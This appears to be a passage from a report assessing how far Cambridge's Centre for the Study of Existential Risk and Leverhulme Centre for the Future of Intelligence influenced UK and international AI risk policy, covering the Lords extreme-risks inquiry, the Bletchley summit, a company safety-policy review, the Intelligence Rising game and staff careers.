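The simplest way to divide the credit is to give each of the 14 institutions an equal share. Cambridge then gets one fourteenth, or about 7%. Another way is to give the credit to the people who led the work. Brundage and Avin chaired the workshop, led the drafting and came first in the order of contribution, so Oxford and Cambridge would get half each. The table also includes an equal share for each author, using the first affiliation that each person gave:

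| Rule | Cambridge | Oxford | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each institution | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Equal share for each author | 15% | 31% | 12% |
| Equal share for each of the two leaders | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Cambridge's share of the credit is seven times as large under the leadership rule as under the institutional one. Equal shares for each institution would give Cambridge too little, because it had four authors and a co-chair while the University of Bath had one author. But the leadership rule gives no credit to the other 24 authors, including Clark, who helped take the subject to Congress and put it into practice at OpenAI. If the two leaders get half of the credit and the 14 institutions split the other half equally, Cambridge gets 25% plus 3.6%, or about 29%. Between a quarter and a third of the credit for producing the report seems fair.

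Cambridge's share of the credit for the report's effects is smaller than its share for the report itself, because other people and events also contributed to those effects. For example, if the report deserves a fifth of the credit for the staged release of GPT-2, Cambridge's share of the credit for that release is about 6% at the compromise rate, 1.4% if each institution gets an equal share, and 10% under the leadership rule.

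Oxford and OpenAI would probably have published something similar without Cambridge, though perhaps later or with a narrower range of contributors. They had eleven of the authors between them, including Brundage, and both were already interested in the subject.

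## Official documents: did the centres change how Britain prepares for extreme risks?

CSER helped bring about a parliamentary inquiry into how Britain prepares for disasters, and the government later made some of the changes that CSER's researchers wanted. Covid-19 and the government's own reviews also pushed officials towards those changes, so CSER's influence on the inquiry is clearer than its influence on the changes. CFI contributed little to this work, and AI was a small part of it.

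### The national risk assessment

The British government keeps two lists of the dangers facing the country. The National Security Risk Assessment is classified, and officials use it to decide which emergencies to plan for. The National Risk Register is a shorter version for the public. In 2021, a Cabinet Office team called the Civil Contingencies Secretariat compiled both, using information from other departments. For each danger, officials described a "reasonable worst-case scenario", estimated its likelihood and the damage it would do, and plotted the two estimates on a grid.

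At the time, the classified assessment looked only two years ahead. Roger Hargreaves, the Secretariat's director, defended this to the House of Lords committee that published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). He said officials could describe a risk in more detail over a short period, and were less certain how it would develop over a longer one. Critics replied that a two-year assessment misses dangers that are unlikely now but growing.

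An invented example shows why the period matters. Suppose a severe flood has a steady 1% chance of happening each year. A new technology has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in each of the next two years, and then chances of 1%, 3% and 5% in the three years after that. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 minus the chance of none. Over five years, for the technology, that is:

*1 − (0.999² × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 9.0%*

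| Danger | Chance within two years | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| New technology | 0.2% | 9.0% |

Over two years, the flood is ten times as likely as the technological disaster, but over five years the disaster is about twice as likely as the flood. If the danger from AI is growing quickly, a two-year assessment will rank it too low.

The scale for measuring damage also failed to separate disasters that killed thousands from those that killed far more, as Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at CSER, explained in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*. Hilton had studied the system with Caroline Baylon, and they interviewed about a dozen current and former civil servants, mostly before the pandemic. The scale ran from 1 to 5, each step covered death tolls about five times as high as the one before, and the top score began at 1,000 deaths. Hilton calculated that Covid-19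 would have scored 7 or 8 if the scale had continued, but it received the same score as a disaster that killed 1,500 people.

### How the inquiry came about

CSER was trying to interest Parliament in these problems before Covid-19. In CSER's main submission to the peers, Avin and colleagues mentioned that its researchers had proposed an All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which existed by 2018. In these informal groups, MPs and peers from different parties discuss a subject and press ministers about it, but they have no power to change the law or summon witnesses. CSER can take some credit for the idea, though the group's existence is little evidence that it changed any policy.

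The link between CSER and the Lords inquiry is more direct. Hilton reported producing the 2020 paper with Baylon alongside work for Martin Rees, who was arguing for a House of Lords committee on risk. The Lords appointed one on 15 October 2020, and Rees became a member. Hilton took part in the campaign, so this account is good evidence that CSER's people tried to get an inquiry. However, the Lords appointed the committee seven months after Britain's first lockdown, when some sort of inquiry into national planning was already likely.

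Rees might have had much the same influence without CSER. When he helped to found the centre, he was already a member of the Lords and a former president of the Royal Society, and he had written a book about threats to civilisation nine years earlier. One committee member said Rees's writing had encouraged them to join and named his book *On the Future*, according to *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a transcript on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary debates. CSER did give Rees colleagues and research to draw on.

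Two other members, David Triesman and the former defence secretary Des Browne, declared that they were visiting researchers at CSER, so three of the committee's twelve members had ties to the centre. Robert Mair was another link to Cambridge, as the founding head of CSIC, the university's centre for research on infrastructure and construction.

### The committee's use of the evidence

The committee received 99 written submissions, including one from CSER and one from Hilton, and questioned 85 witnesses. Simon Beard of CSER and Stephen Cave of CFI gave evidence together on 13 January 2021. All three committee members with CSER ties attended that session, according to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). Catherine Rhodes, CSER's executive director, answered questions on biosecurity, although the committee listed her under a research group at St Catharine's College.

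The committee quoted the centres several times in its report. It cited Beard's warning about the "hype" around futures work (organised attempts to imagine and prepare for what may happen) and Beard's advice that such work should be transparent, open to challenge and carried out by a diverse group. It also quoted CSER's view that countries need international agreements to reduce global risks. CSER reported these citations on its website as a contribution to the inquiry. They are evidence that the committee used the centres' work, the second of the five links between research and safer AI, but the committee quoted dozens of other witnesses in the same way.

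CSER's most distinctive proposal had less success. Avin and colleagues recommended analysing an extreme risk in three parts: the vital system it might damage, how the damage could spread around the world, and why people might fail to stop it. In a pandemic, for instance, a virus attacks the human body, travels through transport networks and human contact, and gets out of control if officials identify it too late. Each part suggests a different remedy. The committee chose another scheme, by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn, which sorts risks by features such as how uncertain their likelihood is and whether the damage would be permanent. Renn had given evidence in person, and Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland already used versions of his scheme.

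Hilton's proposals were closer to the final report. Hilton wanted an independent Chief Risk Officer in government, a post common in large companies, with a unit to oversee risk assessment. The committee recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer at the head of a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience. It also recommended that officials judge how vulnerable the country was to each danger, as well as how likely each was. Hilton had supported that idea, but so had infrastructure researchers led by Jim Hall of Oxford.

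In its reply, the government agreed with the aim of stronger oversight but promised only to give the proposed office and post "further consideration". Its Resilience Framework, published in December 2022, created a Head of Resilience, a senior official inside the Cabinet Office, but did not give Parliament the independent critic that Hilton and the committee had wanted.

### Three changes to the assessment

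The government revised its method for assessing risks after the inquiry. The Resilience Framework promised a longer timescale, more than one scenario for each risk and attention to chronic risks, which build up slowly instead of striking suddenly. New editions of the National Risk Register followed in August 2023 and January 2025, and a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. The table compares three of the changes with what the centres and the committee had asked for:

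| Change | Evidence from the centres | Committee's recommendation | Government's later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer horizon | Hilton called two years inadequate; CSER asked for regular foresight | Five years, with 15-year assessments for chronic, unlikely and very serious risks | Five years for accidents and natural hazards, two for malicious threats |
| Chronic risks | CSER asked officials to study indirect harms and how risks interact | A 15-year assessment alongside the five-year one | Separate treatment from 2023, and an analysis of 26 chronic risks in 2025 |
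| AI | CSER asked for foresight on AI and international rules for its military use | More frequent assessment of any fast-changing risk | AI named as a chronic risk in 2023 |

The centres' evidence on how far ahead the government should look was mixed. CSER's main submission recommended more foresight but did not mention the two-year limit. Hilton did, and pointed out that officials had looked five years ahead until 2019, so the government's new position is partly a return to its old one. The committee relied on other people when it criticised the limit, including Toby Harris, chair of the National Preparedness Commission, and the disaster researcher Carina Fearnley. Its strongest evidence came from Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who told the peers, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

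The longer horizon also has an exception that matters for AI safety. Officials still assess malicious threats over two years, so they would assess a terrorist's use of AI over that period but could assess an AI accident over five years. The shorter period makes some sense because the plans of terrorists and hostile states are hard to predict. But the tools available to them may change a great deal in three years, as the 2018 report on malicious use had argued.

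The separate list of chronic risks is closer to what the committee wanted than to anything specific in CSER's submission. Avin and colleagues had asked officials to consider how a slow harm might combine with other problems, as when climate change worsens food shortages, which then lead to conflict, but they had not proposed a separate category. A separate list gives slow problems more attention, but it could also encourage officials to consider them apart from sudden ones, a habit CSER's researchers were trying to break. The value of the 2025 analysis depends on whether departments use the two lists together.

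The committee's detailed proposals for the national assessment did not mention AI, although both centres had sent witnesses to its session on technology. Beard and Cave appeared with a data specialist from Rolls-Royce and an editor from the *Financial Times*, and the committee recorded that all four valued international efforts to deal with AI's risks. The member who had joined because of Rees's writing told the Lords in 2023 that they had expected to deal with extreme risks from new technologies such as AI. Instead, the committee had found that the government rarely thought more than two years ahead.

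The August 2023 register did include AI, but events since the inquiry explain this better than evidence from early 2021. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by June 2023 the prime minister had announced an international summit on AI safety. The entry was short, and its examples of harm were disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, not the danger that had worried Jaan Tallinn. Naming AI in a register does not oblige a company to test its models or a department to prepare for an accident. It could help by leading officials to plan for one, but the most detailed plans would probably be secret.

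### Other causes of the changes

Covid-19 is the most obvious alternative explanation. In its 2017 register, the government estimated that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people. By January 2023, Covid-19 had killed about 211,000 people in Britain, according to the opening speaker in the Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Ministers could see that the system had failed without a research centre telling them. The committee's chair, James Arbuthnot, called the pandemic "a wake-up call for us all" in PoliticsHome's *Covid is a harsh reminder that we must start planning for future emergencies*.

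The pandemic explains why the government wanted to change its system, but it is a weaker explanation for the changes the government chose. The government could have prepared thoroughly for another coronavirus and neglected other risks. Hilton warned about this tendency, using the example of governments that tighten financial rules after a crash and relax them before the next one. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also used the pandemic to argue for wider reform. With researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, they sent evidence about the National Risk Register to another parliamentary inquiry, on Britain's readiness for future outbreaks. This evidence may have helped to keep attention on unfamiliar disasters, though many of the committee's other witnesses argued for the same thing.

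The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) welcomed the committee's work but stated that officials had identified many of the improvements "separately", through internal exercises and other reports. Some evidence supports this claim, although a government has an obvious reason to say it had already thought of its critics' ideas. Vallance had criticised the two-year outlook while still in office. The government's improvements to training in futures methods, which the committee also wanted, dated from a defence and foreign policy review in March 2021, nine months before the committee reported.

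The Cabinet Office also asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method for assessing risks. This was similar to Hilton's suggestion that an academic institute should give an independent second opinion, as happens in Switzerland. The government called the Academy's review "semi-independent" and did not attribute the idea to Hilton. It also said several hundred people from departments, local emergency forums, universities and elsewhere had contributed to the wider review. CSER could have been among them, but it would have had to be unusually persuasive to change the result.

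The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that advises the government on extreme risks, may also have contributed to the changes. It campaigned for many of the same reforms, and some of its staff had worked at the Cambridge centres. Its influence can't be neatly separated from CSER's, because researchers in this small field shared ideas before they put them to ministers. The 2025 documents may also reflect the public inquiry into Covid-19, whose first report, in July 2024, criticised the government's dependence on a single scenario for each risk and called for a new approach.

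The committee had more direct access to ministers than any of its witnesses did. Its members saw a restricted version of the classified assessment and suggested changes to it in two private conversations with the ministers responsible. The government later wrote that it had "engaged closely" with them on this subject. These contacts are the best evidence that the inquiry affected the assessment. They also make Rees's seat on the committee important, because he could bring CSER's ideas into its discussions even when none of its published paragraphs cited CSER.

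His seat also makes the inquiry a weaker test of CSER's work. The committee chose CSER's recommendations from 99 submissions and quoted the centre with approval, but this was not an independent judgement, because three of the twelve peers who wrote the report already had connections to CSER. He had helped found the centre and had campaigned for the committee, and the other two were visiting researchers. Nothing about this was improper, since all three declared their connections and the other nine members had to agree to the findings.

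### What would prove influence

A match between a recommendation and a later policy is weak evidence when the policy was likely anyway. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that CSER's evidence contributed to the longer horizon. The observer also estimates a 95% chance that the government would lengthen the horizon if CSER had influence, and an 80% chance that it would do so if CSER had none. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the change raises the observer's estimate only slightly:

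*(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 23%*

An unusual match would be much stronger evidence of influence. Suppose there was a 30% chance that officials would adopt CSER's three-part analysis if the centre had influence, but only a 2% chance that they would arrive at it otherwise. If they had adopted it, the estimated probability that the centre had influence would rise from 20% to about 79%. These figures are invented, but the difference between a common match and an unusual one is real. A longer horizon was a common request, and the committee did not adopt the one proposal that would have been easy to trace back to Cambridge.

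Drafts and officials' recollections would be better evidence of influence than similar wording, and the clearest proof would be a note to ministers giving CSER's reasons for a change. *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), written by eight people on CSER's behalf, was submitted to the Cabinet Office in September 2021 as evidence on the planned resilience strategy. The submission shows that CSER's advice reached the government, but not that officials used it. In the introduction to its 2022 response, the government credited the committee, the National Audit Office, the Royal Academy of Engineering and several internal reviews, but neither Cambridge centre.

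Universities also submit "impact case studies" to the Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise that helps decide how much public research money each university gets. Each case study describes a benefit from the university's research and names people or documents that can confirm it. These sources can be useful, but universities have an incentive to choose their most flattering examples. The 2021 exercise considered only effects up to the end of 2020, so a case study from that round could have covered the parliamentary group or the creation of the Lords committee, but not the committee's findings or any later changes.

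No published document from the Lords inquiry or the government's response proves that the centres changed the national assessment. The Lords committee could not follow this up because it ceased to exist the day it published its report. Government departments normally send historical records to the National Archives after about twenty years, so the papers behind the 2022 reforms may become public in the early 2040s.

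## Policy records: advice on AI in Britain and abroad

Staff of the Cambridge centres have advised governments and international bodies on AI for years, and a few of their proposals resemble later policies. There is far more evidence that they reached decision-makers, for example at meetings or through committees, and advised them than that their advice changed any decisions.

### Advisory roles

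Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has had the widest access. According to his biography for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI, 2025), he has advised the British government "up to Ministerial level", the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Global Partnership on AI, in which governments cooperate on responsible uses of AI. His biography at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSAP) makes the same claims in almost the same words, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Neither dates the advice or names a document that resulted from it. SCAI also called him CSER's director, although S. M. Amadae already held that post.

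CSER's written submissions are easier to assess. In 2019, its researchers and several colleagues sent a proposal for the international governance of AI to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield commented on the draft ethics guidelines of an expert group advising the European Union. The table lists the known roles and submissions on AI:

| Body | Role or advice | Date | Resulting text |
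|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | Ó hÉigeartaigh advised on risks from AI | By April 2025 | None named |
| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | Ó hÉigeartaigh advised on risks from AI | By April 2025 | None named |
| United Nations | Ó hÉigeartaigh advised on risks from AI | By April 2025 | None named |
| UN panel on digital cooperation | CSER researchers and others proposed a system of AI governance | 2019 | The panel's report of June 2019 |
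| EU expert group on AI | Avin and Belfield commented on draft guidelines | 2019 | Final guidelines of April 2019 |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai | Ó hÉigeartaigh co-chaired the international governance programme | By April 2025 | None named |
| World Internet Conference, Beijing | Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the AI safety and governance programme | April 2025 | None named |

The UN panel received over 150 submissions and chose CSER's as one of five to highlight at an online public meeting. Highlighting the proposal did not commit the panel to adopting it.

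In comments to the EU group, Avin and Belfield drew attention to the 2018 report on malicious use. CSER later said that their advice had helped to influence the group's guidelines and had affected behaviour across Europe. The final guidelines did ask developers to consider how malicious people might abuse their systems, but the group heard from more than 500 contributors, and security specialists had long made the same point. The guidelines were voluntary, so the claim about behaviour would need evidence from the companies that followed them.

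The University of Cambridge has claimed too much credit for CSER in at least one case. Its *Existential risk* says CSER's team had a "significant effect on UK and international policy" by creating the parliamentary group on future generations, but Cambridge students set up that group, with CSER researchers as mentors. CSER has also tried to teach other researchers how to advise governments. Its *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* bases its tips on six engagements that the centre considered successful, and nobody can estimate how often the advice works without the unsuccessful ones.

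### The Bletchley summit

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but not Cambridge, CSER or CFI. Someone from Cambridge may still have attended on behalf of another organisation. Jess Whittlestone, formerly of Cambridge, attended the first day for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

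CFI's most direct contribution was a review of AI companies' safety policies. On 27 October, the government published 42 practices that it wanted developers of the most advanced AI to follow, and six companies published their own policies at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Fifteen researchers from several institutions gave each company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might meet and 0 for each it did not, so the maximum score was 84. At least two people checked every score.

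| Company | Score | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Little about checking its training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | No published plan for handling more capable models |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished plan |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Had not published that plan |
| Amazon | 58% | E | No commitment to outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | F | Weak security for its models and weak controls on misuse |

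None of the six companies let outsiders examine its training data, and none was ready to withdraw a model quickly in the worst case. All six met the practice of doing safety research, but the reviewers took this as a sign that the government had worded that practice too vaguely. The reviewers published their spreadsheet so that readers could change the scores.

The review gave the public a quick way to compare long, technical documents, but small differences in score mean little. A score of 75% is 63 points and 74% is 62, so one changed judgement would have put OpenAI level with Google DeepMind. Anthropic seems to have lost points because it misread the government's question about data. The reviewers also assessed what companies wrote, and a company can write a good policy without following it.

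Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wanted companies to publish plans setting out the extra safeguards that each new level of model capability would require. Only Anthropic had done so. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, all six companies and ten others promised to publish such plans. The review may have added some pressure, but the government had asked for the plans before CFI's reviewers did.

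The review came too late to affect the decision to found the UK's AI Safety Institute. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the Institute on 26 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), which Whittlestone wrote at Cambridge with Jack Clark of Anthropic, is more likely to have influenced the decision. They argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do, so that officials need not rely on companies for warnings. The Institute does much of this. However, it grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up earlier in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political priority, and Anthropic was making similar arguments to governments. Although a Cambridge researcher gave good advice early, the paper does not show that ministers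 acted on it.

Cambridge's influence on the Bletchley Declaration, which the participating countries agreed on the first day, is just as hard to trace. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described the declaration as a consensus on AI's opportunities and risks and on the need to act together. The governments accepted that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm if people deliberately misused them or lost control of them. Delegates discussed both dangers at the roundtables summarised in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). CSER had worked on these dangers for a decade, but so had researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, and both universities were on the list of attendees. The UK government had also consulted hundreds of people and organisations before the summit.

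Other Cambridge researchers made proposals that week through ai@cam (2023), the University's general AI programme. David Krueger called for rapid progress on tools for evaluating advanced systems, and Verity Harding called for international collaboration. They made these arguments publicly as the summit was starting, when diplomats had probably settled most of the declaration. The proposals are better evidence of Cambridge's interest in AI than of the two centres' influence.

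After the summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh set out his own proposals in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*. He wanted regulators to have the power to intervene at each stage of a model's development, as they can with new medicines. He also hoped that the next two summits would produce a consensus on international regulation, but they did not. The companies' promises in Seoul were voluntary, and Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025.

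### Dialogue with China

Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued after Bletchley that any international effort to manage AI must include China, because Chinese AI was likely to advance rapidly and China's rules on generative AI were among the most robust in the world. He had made a fuller case for dialogue in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), which he wrote with Whittlestone, Yang Liu of Cambridge and two researchers in Beijing. They thought that mistrust between East Asia and the West came more from misunderstanding, and less from fundamental disagreement, than people usually supposed.

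They gave two reasons why countries with real disagreements could still cooperate. Countries can agree on some uses of AI without agreeing on others, and they can support the same practical rule for different reasons. For example, two governments with opposite views on privacy might both want a person to authorise any nuclear launch, one mainly because it fears accidents and the other because it fears losing political control of its weapons. The five authors thought academics could help prepare for cooperation by translating important documents, exchanging researchers and planning joint research.

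There are good objections to this approach. Chinese academics may have little influence over their government or its AI companies, and some safety research also helps developers build more capable systems. A conference such as the World Internet Conference can also give its hosts prestige without committing them to anything. Its founders include two Chinese internet agencies (the national emergency response team and the network information centre), Alibaba and Tencent. A foreign adviser may therefore reach influential people there, but the organisers can use the adviser's presence to suggest that outsiders approve of Chinese policy.

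In April 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke by video link to one of the conference's meetings, a workshop in Hong Kong. His published remarks were very general. According to China Daily (2025), he called for more cooperation between countries and for help so that poorer ones could benefit from AI, and he praised a new report on AI and sustainable development. China Daily named him as co-leader of the conference's AI safety programme, while his biographies list a similar role at the World AI Conference, a separate event. It is unclear whether he held both posts or one account names the wrong conference.

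The Singapore conference on 26 April 2025, for which SCAI had published his biography, produced a more specific text, the *Singapore Consensus*. In it, researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere agreed on priorities for technical safety research, including assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after their release. Singapore's government convened the meeting and about a hundred people took part, so the Cambridge centres' share of the credit is small. But the document shows that Chinese and American researchers could still agree on technical questions while their governments competed.

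In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh's conference roles do not show that he contributed to that decision. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI's risks in Geneva in May 2024, so they had contacts of their own. Convincing evidence of a link would be that an official took part in the academic exchanges and then helped plan the dialogue, or that researchers drafted an item on its agenda.

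### Intelligence Rising

Since 2018, Cambridge researchers have also tried to reach decision-makers through a role-playing game, Intelligence Rising. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* reports that Avin came up with the idea at the centre. In 2017, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he had played a three-person game about the future of AI "which did not end well". Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University then designed the new game together, and Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity set up in 2022, now runs it.

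A standard session has four to twelve players, takes about four hours and works like this:

1. A facilitator explains the rules and divides the players into teams. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), there are typically four, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.
2. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, decide what research to pursue and take other actions, openly or in secret.
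3. The facilitator uses the rules to work out the results, and random events can upset the teams' plans.
4. Play continues for ten to fourteen years of game time. Early versions usually stopped when a team developed AI powerful enough to change society irreversibly.
5. The facilitator sums up what happened.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reported more than 30 trial events with 3 to 70 participants. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In most of these games, the companies ended up racing. Companies emphasised safety to governments but often neglected it internally, and governments that were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader.

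These results are weak evidence about what real governments and companies would do. The designers gave the teams conflicting objectives and later added conditions for winning, so some of the racing comes from the rules. Players also don't face the real consequences of starting a war. The game is better suited to showing people how a race might develop and letting them practise responding. One of its stated aims is to make extremely powerful AI feel more plausible, which could correct complacency but could also make players too confident in one dramatic story.

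CSER lists PhD students and leading AI laboratories among those who have used the game. It names no government body, though government officials are an intended audience and some may have joined games organised for others. In March 2025, Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that he still hoped to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration.

It is not known whether the game has changed any decisions. The organisers survey players before and after a session, but the 2025 paper relies on the impressions of facilitators, several of whom had helped to create the game. About half of the games were unpaid, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, so money was probably not the facilitators' main motive, but people who run a game unpaid tend to believe in it. Surveys could show that players changed their minds, but to show an effect on policy, researchers would have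 to track players' decisions at work and compare them with those of similar people who had not played.

### AI ethics, inequality and public narratives

Much of CFI's policy work concerns how people use AI now. In *Ethical and Societal Implications of Algorithms, Data, and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report for the Nuffield Foundation, Whittlestone and colleagues at CFI argued that lists of principles help little when the principles conflict. A hospital might improve its diagnoses by collecting more data, but its patients would lose some privacy. They urged researchers and policymakers to identify such conflicts and work out how to resolve them. In a 2018 report on stories about AI, CFI and the Royal Society warned that popular portrayals of humanlike robots could mislead the public and distort debates about regulation.

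*Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), by Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth of CFI, examined hiring software whose sellers claimed it could judge a candidate's personality from video without regard to race or gender. Drage, Mackereth and a group of Cambridge students built a simple version and found that changes in lighting or clothing could alter a person's score. The paper gave employers and regulators useful advice, but it wasn't the reason the EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, because the European Commission had already proposed that in 2021.

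People disagree about whether such work counts as AI safety. Those who say it does point out that AI already harms people, as Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, did when the University of Oxford (2023) collected reactions to the Bletchley summit. An unfair decision about a job or a prison sentence seriously harms the person concerned. The remedies also overlap, since a regulator that can make a company open its hiring software to inspection has some of the powers and skills needed to inspect a more dangerous system.

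Those who don't count research on AI's social effects as safety work are mostly worried about human extinction or a permanent loss of control. A method that makes hiring software fairer may not help with a system that can deceive the people testing it. If every study of AI's social effects counts as safety, donors who want to reduce extreme risks can't tell which groups are doing so. Public attention is limited, and each side fears losing it to the other. Ó hÉigeartaigh said after Bletchley that extreme risks must not distract from bias and misinformation.

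Researchers at the Cambridge centres have tried to narrow this gap. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl of Oxford and Whittlestone argued that the usual division into near-term and long-term mixes up several questions, such as how capable the AI is, how soon its effects will arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they might be. A study of today's facial recognition, for example, may concern a lasting loss of political freedom. After the summit and the public events held alongside it, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found more agreement than disagreement between the two groups.

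The hiring research counts as AI safety on a broad definition, because it tested a product that could unfairly deny people work. The research on stories counts only if it leads to better decisions about AI, which is harder to show. Someone concerned only with extinction risk would give both much less weight. Rachel Adams, CFI's executive director, told the Institute for Technology and Humanity that she wanted AI to develop "in the public interest", which includes safety but is much broader.

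## Career records: where the researchers went

Research centres also influence governments and companies when their researchers take jobs there. A CSER researcher went on to run a grant programme at the British government's AI Safety Institute, a CFI philosopher joined Google DeepMind, and a researcher from both centres took charge of AI policy at a London think tank. These are selected successes, and the later jobs of most former staff have not been checked. Some of the best-known researchers were also already working on extreme risks when Cambridge hired them.

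### CSER's former staff

A fair study of careers follows everyone on a staff list, because starting with well-known names leaves out people who changed field and makes a centre look more successful than it was. In January 2025, CSER listed 18 current staff and 29 former staff, who had held jobs ranging from research assistant to executive director. The table sorts the 29 by their latest known post after leaving CSER's staff, which may not be their current job.

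| Type of later post | People | Share | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 4 | 14% | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and John Burden (CFI), Adrian Currie (Exeter), Tatsuya Amano (Queensland) |
| AI safety or governance organisation | 1 | 3% | Jess Whittlestone (Centre for Long-Term Resilience) |
| AI company | 0 | 0% | None known |
| Government | 0 | 0% | None known |
| Other | 0 | 0% | None known |
| Not checked | 24 | 83% | |

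Because 24 careers are unchecked, the true share of researchers at AI safety or governance organisations could be from 3% to 86%, and the counts of zero are equally uncertain.

Two of the five known moves were to posts unrelated to AI safety. Currie left in September 2018 for a lectureship in philosophy, and Amano was due to start a research fellowship in Australia the following January, as CSER reported at the time. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Burden largely stayed, and now help to run the joint programme, AI:FAR. Only Whittlestone is known to have moved to a separate organisation that works on AI policy.

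Many former CSER staff probably work outside AI, because the centre hired for all its subjects. Its recruits between 2018 and 2020 included a specialist in climate negotiations, a zoologist, a researcher on food security and a geoscientist who had developed video games about volcanoes. At least five of the 29 worked on AI: Ó hÉigeartaigh, Burden, Whittlestone, Matthijs Maas and Yang Liu. The three whose later posts are known all stayed in the field.

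Staff lists need dates to be useful. CSaP's undated list, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, names Luke Kemp and Julius Weitzdörfer as research associates, but CSER listed both as former staff in January 2025.

CFI's former staff are harder to identify. Only four of its roughly forty associate fellows are listed as having worked at the centre before. On its recruitment page, CFI told applicants that its staff had gone on to "secure tenure and other positions" at institutions including the universities of Toronto, Glasgow and Oxford and the London School of Economics, but it gave no names or numbers. All four are universities, so the claim is better evidence that CFI helped to build an academic field, as the Leverhulme Trust wanted, than that it supplied people to AI safety organisations.

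### Staff, visitors and affiliates

The centres deserve more credit for the work of their staff than for that of visitors or affiliates, because they paid the staff and chose much of what they worked on. Visitors came for weeks or months, often while they belonged to another institution. Affiliates have a title and some continuing contact with a centre, but not a job there. Twenty of CSER's 29 former staff became affiliates after they left, and the centre had 26 other affiliates in January 2025.

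Counting affiliates as former staff would greatly exaggerate Cambridge's influence. Allan Dafoe, for example, is a CSER affiliate who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in Oxford, so his career is a poor measure of what CSER achieved.

Jaime Sevilla had a closer connection to CSER, but as a visitor. He stayed until April 2020, working on ways to forecast the effects of new technologies such as AI and quantum computing. He later co-founded and now directs Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, including how much computing power and money companies put into it. CSER may have helped him by supporting him while he developed an interest that became central to Epoch AI's work, but his visit was too short to count Epoch AI as a Cambridge achievement.

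The table gives the best-documented cases:

| Person | Connection with the centres | Later or latest known post |
|---|---|---|
| Jess Whittlestone | Staff at CFI from 2018 to 2021, with joint work at CSER | Head of AI policy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Shahar Avin | CSER staff | UK AI Safety Institute from 2024, on loan from CSER |
| Haydn Belfield | CSER staff from January 2017 | Still on CSER's staff in January 2025 |
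| Matthijs Maas | CSER staff | Affiliate of CSER and associate fellow of CFI; main job not checked |
| Henry Shevlin | CFI staff | Google DeepMind from May 2026, and part-time at CFI |
| Jaime Sevilla | CSER visitor, then affiliate | Director of Epoch AI |
| Amritha Jayanti | CSER summer visitor in 2019 | Harvard's Belfer Center |

### Moves into government, policy and industry

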